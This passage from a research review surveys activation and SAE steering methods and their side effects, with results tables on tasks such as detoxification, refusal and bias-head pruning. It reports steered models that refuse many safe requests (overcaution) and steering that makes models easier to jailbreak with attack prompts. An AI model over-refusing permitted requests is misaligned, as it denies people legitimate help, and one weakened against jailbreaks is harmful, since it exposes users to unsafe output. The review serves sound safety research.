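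Their explanation is feature splitting. An SAE often divides one concept among several similar features, and some of these get a low score even though they would steer well. Their method, NIFS, works through a longer list from the top. It takes each high-ranking feature as a core feature, adds the features on the list whose directions are most similar to it, and stops when it has *k* in all. Each neighbour then gets a reduced strength:

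$$z'_i = z_i \cdot \max_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the neighbour's original strength, and the maximum is its cosine similarity to the closest core feature. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.4 gets 40% of its original strength.

NIFS improved four existing SAE methods on tasks such as making text less toxic, but the gains were small. The largest gain in detoxification was in Llama 2 7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%, while the same method's score in Gemma 2 2B rose from 73.77% to 73.79%. In Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 results improved, none by more than 2.75 points. On a test of whether Gemma 2 2B relies on its prompt or its memory, a plain difference vector scored 60.3%, slightly above every SAE method with or without NIFS. Liu and colleagues did not include prompting among their baselines, so their results are not direct evidence about the gap that AxBench found.

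### Choosing a better strength

An open attempt to rebuild Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B and the Eiffel Tower found a very narrow range of useful steering strengths. The model behaved normally below that range and repeated the letter E above it. The best strength was about half the typical length of the residual stream vector at the steered layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest observed activation. Anthropic had steered Claude 3 Sonnet at up to ten times the maximum activation, and it's unclear why steering still worked at so much higher a strength in that model.

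The right strength also depended on the question. When asked who it was, the model at strength 8 described itself as a large metal structure, and at strength 11 it wrote gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower at strength 11 but showed no obvious effect at 8. A fixed strength is therefore a compromise between questions, even for a single feature.

The steered model, at the best single steering strength, reached an overall score of 0.44 on 400 prompts, based on AxBench's three scores. The same model with a one-paragraph system prompt about the Eiffel Tower reached 1.67. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers was only slightly better than steering one.

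Some features may have no useful steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards features that barely affect the output and then tries the rest at increasing strengths. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond even at the highest strength.

### Whether the gap to prompting has closed

Careful feature selection has not made SAE steering as effective as prompting. The best filtered result on AxBench is 0.546, about half the 1.075 for prompting at the same layer. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, also conclude that SAEs are not fully competitive with prompting.

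*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) takes a different approach to steering, training an activation edit to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. On layer 20 of both Gemma models, this edit scored higher than prompting because the answers included the concept more fully, though in the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The method needs training for whatever it steers, so it lacks the main attraction of an SAE, a ready-made collection of features. In other tests in the same paper, combining a prompt with steering followed instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, but made the text less coherent in some models.

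AxBench scores from different papers are not always comparable. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, while prompting scored 0.894 in the original trial. But the 2026 experiment used different instructions and judged answers of 64 tokens instead of 128. It compares two kinds of fine-tuning with each other, and its scores don't show that either one beats prompting.

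### The InstABoost trial

AxBench did not include attention steering. Guardieiro and colleagues compared three attention methods (PASTA, SpotLight and their own InstABoost) with a plain instruction and with five ways of adding or removing a direction in the residual stream. None of the five uses an SAE, so the results don't show whether steering with SAE features works better than attention steering.

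The main results come from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. There are 15 tasks, two of which concern jailbreaks. The other 13 fall into four groups:

- Six emotion tasks tell the model to answer as if it felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. An answer succeeds if a classifier gives the right emotion a score above 0.5.
- Four persona tasks tell it to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth, in multiple-choice or free-text form.
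- Two question-answering tasks ask for the correct answer, using TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).
- One toxicity task asks it to complete a sentence politely when its usual completion is toxic.

For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest success on validation data among those with average fluency of at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. They tried strengths from 0.1 to 1 in six middle layers for the vector methods, five targets from 0.1 to 0.3 for SpotLight, and factors from 1 to 20 for InstABoost. For PASTA, they kept the original strength and used a fixed rule for choosing heads.

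The table gives the share of answers that succeeded. The row for vectors takes the best of the five methods in each group.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Instruction alone | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| Best vector method | 0.585 | 0.527 | 0.590 | 0.480 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
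| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

A plain instruction beat the best vector method in all four groups of tasks, which is consistent with AxBench's results. On some individual tasks, however, a vector method did better. For example, DiffMean made the model sound joyful in 90% of answers, compared with 38% for the instruction and 66% for InstABoost.

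Attention steering clearly helped with emotions, where SpotLight did best. InstABoost led on personas, but its lead over the instruction alone was only slightly larger than the margin of error. On questions, PASTA and SpotLight did worse than the instruction alone and slightly worse than no instruction. Most of that loss was on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 52% to 46% with PASTA and 43% with SpotLight. This fits the theory's prediction that strong steering weakens useful context, which includes the question.

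InstABoost did not improve on the instruction alone for either questions or toxicity. Guardieiro and colleagues write that it never harms the instruction's performance. It did score lower on toxicity, 0.620 against 0.640 for the instruction alone, but that difference is two sentences out of 100, which is too small to be evidence of harm.

The tuning rules favour InstABoost in one respect. Its range of factors starts at 1, which means no steering, so the search can fall back on the instruction alone on tasks where steering doesn't help. SpotLight's lowest target was 0.1 and PASTA had only one strength, so neither could be switched off this way. Part of InstABoost's reliability may come from being able to turn steering off.

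The InstABoost paper also tuned the competing methods, and some of their settings look poor. DiffMean's fluency on the surprise task was 0.20, far below the minimum of 1 the rule required on validation data. A better search might have found a setting that worked. The summary of results also gives two vector methods identical rows, although their scores on individual tasks differ.

The instructions were one to three sentences long and were not tuned. In AxBench, by contrast, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and these prompts averaged 93 tokens in a later reproduction. A longer or better-worded instruction might have matched some of the gains from steering. Guardieiro and colleagues report additional results for Gemma 7B, but that model also dates from 2024, and newer models may follow a plain instruction more reliably.

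### Lost fluency and lost relevance

Vector methods and SpotLight fail in different ways as steering strength increases. Guardieiro and colleagues tracked this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash rate answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance. Relevance here means whether an answer engages with the question, so a wrong answer can still be fully relevant.

DiffMean makes the output incoherent when the steering is too strong. On the sadness task, the model gave a readable answer about art at a strength of 0.4. At 0.6, it produced a string of phrases about loss and grief that never formed a sentence, and scored 0 for both fluency and relevance. The researchers suggest that a large added vector pushes the residual stream into states that did not occur in training. Errors can then carry over from each token to the next, which would explain why the output so often ends in repetition.

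Attention steering only changes how much each token contributes to a head's average, so the head still outputs a mixture of values that the model computed itself. The text can therefore stay grammatical but no longer address the question. With SpotLight at a target of 0.4 on the same task, fluency stayed at 1 while relevance fell from 2 to 0. In another example, the model was asked whether to fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician and instructed to answer as if seeking power. With SpotLight, it answered "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power", which copies the instruction instead of following it.

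InstABoost lost less fluency and relevance as its boosting factor rose from 3 to 19. In the sadness example, its relevance score stayed at 2, though its fluency score fell from 2 to 1.

SpotLight also reduced fluency somewhat, so the two failures are less distinct than the examples suggest. At the settings chosen for the trial, average fluency over the six emotions was 1.76 for the instruction alone, 1.81 for PASTA, 1.74 for InstABoost, 1.42 for SpotLight and 1.20 for DiffMean. Most of SpotLight's lead over InstABoost on emotions came from anger, where SpotLight succeeded every time but had a fluency of 1.16, while InstABoost succeeded in 78% of answers and had a perfect fluency of 2.00.

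The failures a study can detect depend on what it measures. Guardieiro and colleagues required a minimum fluency when tuning but set no minimum for relevance. Their emotion classifier gives an angry answer full marks even if it ignores the question, so some of SpotLight's successes may be such answers. AxBench's score would count them as failures, because an answer that gets 0 for following the instruction gets 0 overall.

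## Tests of side effects and of changed conditions

Developers usually test a steered model on the behaviour they want to change and on one or two benchmarks of general ability. Some researchers have instead looked for harm, either by measuring behaviours that nobody meant to change or by keeping the steering fixed and changing the prompts. Most of them steer with directions found by comparing activations on two sets of texts, not with SAE features, and all of them use models with at most 13 billion parameters.

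### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

In an early test of this kind, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used an SAE to try to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and gave the model one harmful request, which it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to a high value, checked the effect on 250 other requests, and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

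They compared it with a system prompt about safety and with PASTA, which steered attention toward that system prompt. The first two columns use WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, many of them written to mislead the model. The third column gives the success rate of attacks spread over several conversation turns. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | Successful multi-turn attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
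|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| PASTA | 91.6% | 56.4% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25% that guessing would give. The team found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the drop. The steered model chose option C far more often than the other options, and it lost accuracy in every group of subjects, including mathematics.

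The system prompt stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the feature did, and it barely reduced general ability. PASTA made the model refuse more single requests, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often with it than with no intervention.

O'Brien and colleagues also steered a feature that was active in the same refusal but has no obvious connection with safety. Turning it up makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature. One steered answer credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from steering any single feature strongly, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Anthropic had found a similar limit on how strongly features in Claude 3 Sonnet could usefully be steered, along with off-target effects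 on bias.

A shorter test on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, refusals of safe ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The Phi-3 SAE was small, and the team suggests that a larger one might contain a narrower refusal feature with fewer side effects, but they did not test this.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

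Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour or induce misalignment, and a test of general knowledge may not reveal either. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) therefore used 17 datasets to test models in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered one of the first three at a time and measured the effect on the other six. The main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the five steering methods used an SAE.

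Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the changes outside the target area:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset *d* before and after steering, and *n* is the number of datasets outside the target area. If three scores change by 0, 3 and −6 points, the entanglement is about 3.9 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts the same as an accidental loss of the same size.

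Reasoning changed least in this study, with entanglement below 2% whichever area was steered. Reasoning benchmarks, the most common check on a steered model, were therefore the least likely to detect a change. Social behaviour (which here includes flattering the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging the conversation) and moral and political judgement changed most, by over 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models.

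This seems to contradict the large losses in Phi-3 Mini. The main reason for the difference is probably that Siu and colleagues filtered out settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. When they removed this filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases, often more than doubling.

Some side effects had no consistent direction. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. In one Llama experiment, it also made the model less safe, more openly biased and less accurate on moral questions. In Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers on BBQ could make the model agree more often with toxic statements about social groups. A developer can't infer these effects from the behavior being targeted or from results on another model.

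The Llama experiment used conditional steering, which is meant to limit side effects by applying the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts the vector is intended for. On average, this gave a better balance of gains and side effects for harmfulness and hallucination. It did badly for bias, probably because bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions the researchers used to set the threshold, so the vector was active too often.

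Siu and colleagues summarise each method by dividing its improvement on the target by its entanglement. For hallucination, this ratio exceeded 1 in only two of the 15 combinations of method and model. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that performance on the target got worse. By that reading, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average in Gemma. Siu and colleagues instead interpret a negative ratio as a sign that entanglement grew more than the target improved.

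### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only what it is supposed to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three requirements. General specificity means that the intervention preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still does so when the prompts change.

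Goyal and Daumé tested these requirements on the opposite problem from the Phi-3 study. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods, again without SAEs, to reduce such refusals in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The related behaviour to preserve was refusal of harmful requests, and all five methods included some way of protecting it, for example by adding such refusals to the examples that defined the steering direction.

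Steering reduced unnecessary refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless questions the model answered rose from 84% to between 88% and 94%. Steering also mostly preserved general ability. The only significant loss was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a trained steering vector lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

The next table shows safety scores for answers to harmful requests, first for plain requests and then for requests inside a jailbreak prompt. A score of 100 means a safety classifier found nothing harmful. The ranges cover the five methods.

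| Model | Plain, no steering | Plain, steered | Jailbreak, no steering | Jailbreak, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 87–98 | 55 | 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 85–93 | 60 | 42–55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 87–96 | 92 | 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44–50 |

Tests using only plain requests would show little or no loss of safety, but with jailbreak prompts, every method made every model less safe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of answering harmless questions rose by at most 10 points, while resistance to jailbreaks fell by 19 to 30 points. Explicitly protecting refusals made little difference to this pattern.

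Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak prompt makes the model's activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, so steering affects both kinds of request. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations at one layer, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The jailbreak test combined each of 25 prompts with 100 harmful requests, so it covers only known attacks.

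Steering Phi-3 toward refusal made it refuse safe requests, and steering other models away from refusal made them easier to attack. These results suggest that a single direction rarely separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### One fixed setting under changed conditions

Developers can't readjust the steering strength for every prompt that a deployed model receives. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose one strength per method on separate data and then keep it fixed. Each method has to pass three gates:

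1. Control: on ordinary prompts, the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Further limits apply to accuracy and to variation between prompts.
2. Utility: average accuracy on four benchmarks of general ability may fall by no more than 2 points.
3. Robustness: under every kind of stress, the average probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its ordinary value.

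The stress tests present the same question in a different context or format. One gives the model a role to play, another relabels options A and B as 1 and 2, and a third encodes the question in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

The summary results cover two methods, CAA and ITI, each applied to refusal in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 7B). CAA adds an average difference in activations, as DiffMean does, while ITI uses a direction from a classifier. All eight combinations failed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate in all four models, and ITI passed it in none. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

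The failures of control are partly due to strict thresholds. In Llama 2 7B, CAA raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 in the unsteered model to 0.77, but this gain of 0.12 falls short of the required 0.15.

The robustness results are harder to interpret. Base64 caused the worst score in all eight combinations. The probability of the target answer was then between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The main comparison gives scores only for steered models under stress, so it doesn't show whether the steering failed or the model could not read the question.

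Gemma 7B passed because its original score was low. The score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original. Llama 2 7B scored higher both before and after, but it failed because its score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66% of the original. No method can pass both gates in a model that guesses on Base64 questions, because a method that reaches the 0.70 needed for the control gate and then drops to chance keeps at most 71% of its score.

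Changing the role or the option labels is closer to ordinary use. These changes shifted the refusal score by −0.05 to +0.13 and the hallucination score by −0.15 to +0.02. The shifts are smaller than the Base64 results suggest, but some are as large as the gain from steering.

Ding and colleagues also found that how much ability a model loses depends heavily on the steering method. In Llama 2 7B, CAA changed average accuracy on each of the four benchmarks by no more than 1 point. Steering with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which the activations differ, lowered accuracy by 14 points on MMLU and by 20 on reading comprehension.

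### Vectors that move attention

None of these tests explains why a push toward refusal or truthfulness should damage arithmetic. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, propose one cause. They study vectors added to the queries of attention heads, not to the residual stream. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query of token *i* changes its attention logits:

$$L'_{ij} = L_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

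In this formula, $k_j$ is the key of token *j*, *d* is the length of the key, and λ is the steering strength. Each token's logit changes according to how well its key lines up with the vector. This resembles attention steering, except that nobody has chosen which tokens gain attention. Softmax cancels any change that is the same for all logits, so only differences in how much the logits change affect the attention weights.

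Attention heads usually concentrate on a few tokens. With about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and found that steering often moves attention from them to other tokens. If the focus tokens hold 80% of a head's attention and steering lowers their logits by 1 relative to all the others, their share falls to about 60%. In one example, a steered model working on a math problem wrote that the cost of a pizza was not given, although the prompt stated it.

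One possible remedy is to remove from the vector everything that affects attention differently from token to token. This would also remove the steering, which works only through such differences. In practice, deleting the directions that account for just 20% of the variance in the keys already eliminated most of the effect. The proposed method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), deletes less:

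1. Run the unsteered model on a set of ordinary tasks and record the keys of focus tokens and of other tokens in each head.
2. Take the differences between the two groups of keys, and find the few directions *U* that account for 90% of their total squared length.
3. Delete that part of the steering vector: $r' = r - UU^\top r$.
4. Use the corrected vector only in the 20% of heads where the original would disturb the focus tokens most, and keep the original vector elsewhere.

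Nadaf used the same kind of deletion on the residual stream to remove a persona. SKOP applies the deletion to the steering vector, so attention can still move among the focus tokens or among the other tokens.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. Truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score when the model is steered to be truthful. The ability scores are averages over four steering goals. IFBench tests instruction following, ARC tests scientific reasoning, and HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning.

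| Method | Truthfulness | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA, added to the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Vector added to queries | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| The same vector with SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

The uncorrected query vector lowered the average of the four ability scores by 33 points. SKOP cut that loss to 4 points and kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness.

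The comparison exaggerates what a careful developer would gain from SKOP. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the target behaviour, without considering the model's ability, and applied the other methods' vectors in every layer. CAA's score of 25% on ARC is about what guessing among four options would give, so that model was badly damaged. The other methods would have reduced ability less at gentler settings. But SKOP also preserved ability better across the range of strengths tested, so its advantage does not depend on one extreme setting.

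Long prompts contain more tokens that can draw attention away. In another test, Llama had to find a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of text while a vector steered it to put its answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with the ordinary query vector and 88.2% with SKOP. It put its answer in quotation marks 36.4% of the time with the ordinary vector and 71.6% with SKOP.

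A vector added to the residual stream also reaches the queries of later heads, so it probably moves attention in a similar way. But it changes keys, values and the feedforward blocks too. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Misplaced attention may explain part of the damage from steering with SAE features in Phi-3 Mini, but nobody has measured it there.

### Predicting side effects before steering

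Another approach is to avoid features that are likely to cause trouble. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify them without steering. He measured 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia. For every feature he recorded two properties:

- Stability is how consistently the feature changes the scores of possible next tokens. It is the average cosine similarity between the change in one passage and the mean change over all passages, ignoring the sign.
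- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output.

He then predicted these measurements from facts available in advance, such as how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction promotes particular tokens. For the number of disturbed features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions based on how often or how strongly a feature is active were worse on average in all four models.

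As a practical test, Duan ranked features he had not used to fit the predictions, then used new text to compare those he expected to be cleanest with those he expected to be messiest. In the table, the value for the features expected to be cleanest comes first, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
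| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

In Llama, screening lowered collateral by about a quarter but did not improve stability. The low stability in the two larger models is a separate problem, because an average similarity of about 0.2 means that the same feature pushes the output in largely different directions in different passages, even if it is one of the cleaner features.

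The best single predictor differed from model to model, so a developer would have to steer a sample of features in a new model to fit the predictions, and could then screen the rest with little compute. Replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as large left the side effects predictable but changed which of them screening reduced. The study measures disturbance inside the model and in next-token scores, so it doesn't show that steering a feature with low collateral would have preserved MMLU scores or refusal behaviour.

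### Testing more than one strength and more than one feature

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose a grid of tests that varies the strength and compares the single feature with several features together and with random directions. Using these tests, they found that the disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B produced a philosopher's voice when they increased its strength.

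They found a clearer case in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a feature labeled as being about AI disclaimers reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. It also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which could not be expected from the label. The text stayed as varied as normal text. They screened the other top-ranked features in Qwen and found no further case in which the voice changed and the text stayed coherent. They can't conclude that such features are rare, because Qwen's text had often broken down by the strength at which its voice changed.

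Steering several features together can do damage that tests of each feature alone miss. Three features in Qwen concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers subtracted all three at the same setting, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Methods that steer many features at once, such as CorrSteer, therefore need to be tested with all their features steered together.

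The random directions also made the text about a third less varied. Subtracting five other sets of three features never produced the meaningless codes, but it caused more repetition and other breakdowns than subtracting the original set did. At these strengths, a push in almost any direction damages the text, and the direction affects the kind of damage.

The researchers also found that a standard check for incoherent text, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, can miss most of the damage. For the disclaimer feature in Qwen, it flagged none of the 96 answers steered at a moderate strength. Yet only 12 passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Anyone who uses the standard check to set the steering strength could therefore accept badly damaged text.

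### What counts as equal strength

A fair comparison between two interventions has to hold their strength equal, which can be done in more than one way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this choice in a narrow setting in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They calculated the activations of the same SAE features in two ways, with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate optimisation that fits the residual stream at least as well.

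Their test transfers a grammatical property between two sentences, one that calls for "is" and one that calls for "are". The researchers take the difference between the two sentences in a small group of features, add it to the residual stream of one sentence, and check whether the model then prefers the other sentence's verb. The two ways of calculating activations give slightly different additions. Before comparing their effects, the researchers rescale the second to match the first, either in length or in how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities.

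On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's version switched the verb 175 times. When the two versions had equal length, the other version failed to switch the verb on 11 of those 175 inputs and switched it on one additional input. When they changed the output by equal amounts, their results matched on every input. The two versions therefore appear interchangeable in the second comparison, but not always in the first.

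Part of the agreement under the second rule is built in, because the next-token probabilities it matches include those of the two verbs that the test compares. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answers out of the matching, the versions still agreed better on the verb test than they did without rescaling, but worse than without rescaling on a test with "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs from that second test, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement, so no rule was best in every case.

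The experiment does not rank steering methods, but anyone who ranks them also has to choose how strongly to apply each one. Drake and Eberstadt gave their random directions the same length as the persona direction, while Wang and colleagues turned each feature up until a tenth of the answers were incoherent. A direction to which the model is unusually sensitive would look powerful under the first rule but could look ordinary under the second.

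## An audit of attention heads said to carry bias

A lower bias score after pruning attention heads doesn't establish that those heads carried bias, because removing them may have changed something else that affects the score. Studies that prune heads to reduce bias usually defend their choice of heads with this evidence. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audited one such method, DiffHeads, on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

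### How DiffHeads chooses heads

Han, Song and colleagues published DiffHeads in the Findings of ACL 2026. The method builds on their observation that models give more unfair answers when they have to answer at once than when they reason first. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Ask once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning.
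2. Have a language model label each answer as unfair if it picks a group, or fair if it declines to.
3. Score every head on the unfair answers and, separately, on the fair ones.
4. Prune the heads that score high on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

A head's score depends on what it adds to the residual stream while the model writes its answer. In Alam's version the formula is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \big[\max(0,\; v \cdot W_h z_{r,h})\big]^2$$

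Here *R* is the set of answer tokens, $W_h z_{r,h}$ is what head *h* adds at token *r*, and *v* is a reference direction computed from the answer. If a head adds 3, −2 and 1 along *v* at three tokens, its score is (9 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 3.3, because the negative value counts as zero. Alam took the 20 highest-scoring heads for each label and kept those that appeared only on the unfair list, which left ten heads in each model.

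Han and colleagues report that pruning the heads they found reduced unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step answers, without harming the models' general usefulness.

### The gap between direct and step-by-step answers

Alam first checked the observation behind the method by asking for both direct and step-by-step answers to 60 questions. The prompts gave the model a persona that encouraged it to choose a group. For Qwen, 80.0% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step answers were unfair. For Llama, the rates were 77.8% and 16.7%.

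The gap therefore reproduced in both models, although its exact size is uncertain. Alam's labelling program could not classify 20 of Qwen's 60 step-by-step answers and 24 of Llama's 60, so the lower rates are based on 40 answers for Qwen and 36 for Llama.

### An explanation that failed

Models tend to write shorter answers when they pick a group than when they decline to pick one. In Qwen, unfair answers averaged about 35 tokens and fair ones about 105. A head that is more active in short answers could therefore be mistaken for one that carries bias.

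To test this, Alam scored the heads again, ignoring fairness and comparing long answers with short ones. Across all heads, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored higher on unfair answers tended to score lower on long ones. Several further checks supported this result. For example, scoring only the first 12 tokens of each answer hardly weakened the correlation once Alam allowed for the answers that this check excluded.

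All this evidence came from answers in which length and fairness varied together. To separate them, Alam put the same 60 questions to Qwen with two additional prompts. One asked for a choice followed by a detailed explanation, and the other for a single short sentence. These prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair ones that the original data lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same.

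| Prompt | Correlation of head score with unfair label | Correlation of head score with length | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | +0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Direct answer | +0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Verbose | +0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Step by step | +0.615 | +0.224 | 40 |

The correlation with length was still −0.758 across all 220 answers, but this came largely from differences between the prompts. Within individual prompts, the correlation with length ranged from clearly negative to positive, while the correlation with the unfair label was positive in every prompt.

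Alam treats the terse answers as decisive evidence against length as the explanation. They averaged about ten tokens, and length explained only 1% of the variance in their head scores. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because any effect of length is hard to detect when all the answers are short. The high correlation with the label is more convincing, because such small differences in length could hardly produce it. The comparison between prompts also counts against length. Other things equal, head scores were high for the terse prompt (about 10 tokens per answer) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384), but low for the verbose prompt (about 165).

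The choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variance in head scores, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. The four prompts differ in wording, instruction position and answer format, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. It does show that comparing heads across two prompting styles may select heads that respond to the style.

### Bias and the mention of a group

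The heads' correlation with the unfair label could arise even if they don't carry bias. An unfair answer has to name the group it picks, so a head that helps the model write "men" or "women" would be more active in unfair answers whether or not it contributes to the choice.

Alam's data can't separate these two roles. The labelling program marks an answer as unfair only if it finds a group's name, so every unfair answer contains one. A fair answer could also name a group, as in "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people", but 12 of the 13 fair answers to the terse prompt named none and said, for instance, that the trait does not depend on gender. The label and the presence of a group's name therefore matched in 59 of 60 answers, a correlation of 0.951. Length and the presence of a group's name together explained 53.4% of the variance in head scores, and length and the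 label explained 55.0%, but this difference means nothing because the label and the presence of a name are nearly identical variables.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the two variables would still coincide. Alam suggests changing how researchers obtain the answers, for example by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, or by using the same prompt for the fair and unfair sets.

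Part of this problem comes from Alam's labelling rule. Han and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it can call an answer unfair without finding a group's name in it. The overlap is probably still high in their data, since a model can hardly pick a group without naming it, but nobody has measured it there. Alam measured it only for short answers, which leave little room to name both groups and decline to choose.

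### What happened after pruning

Alam then pruned the selected heads and asked each model 80 new questions. The unfairness rate is the number of unfair answers divided by the number of answers labelled fair or unfair. Because the original paper does not clearly define the reference direction *v*, Alam tried two readings, taking it either from the model's final layer or from each head's own layer. In Qwen, the resulting sets had only two of ten heads in common.

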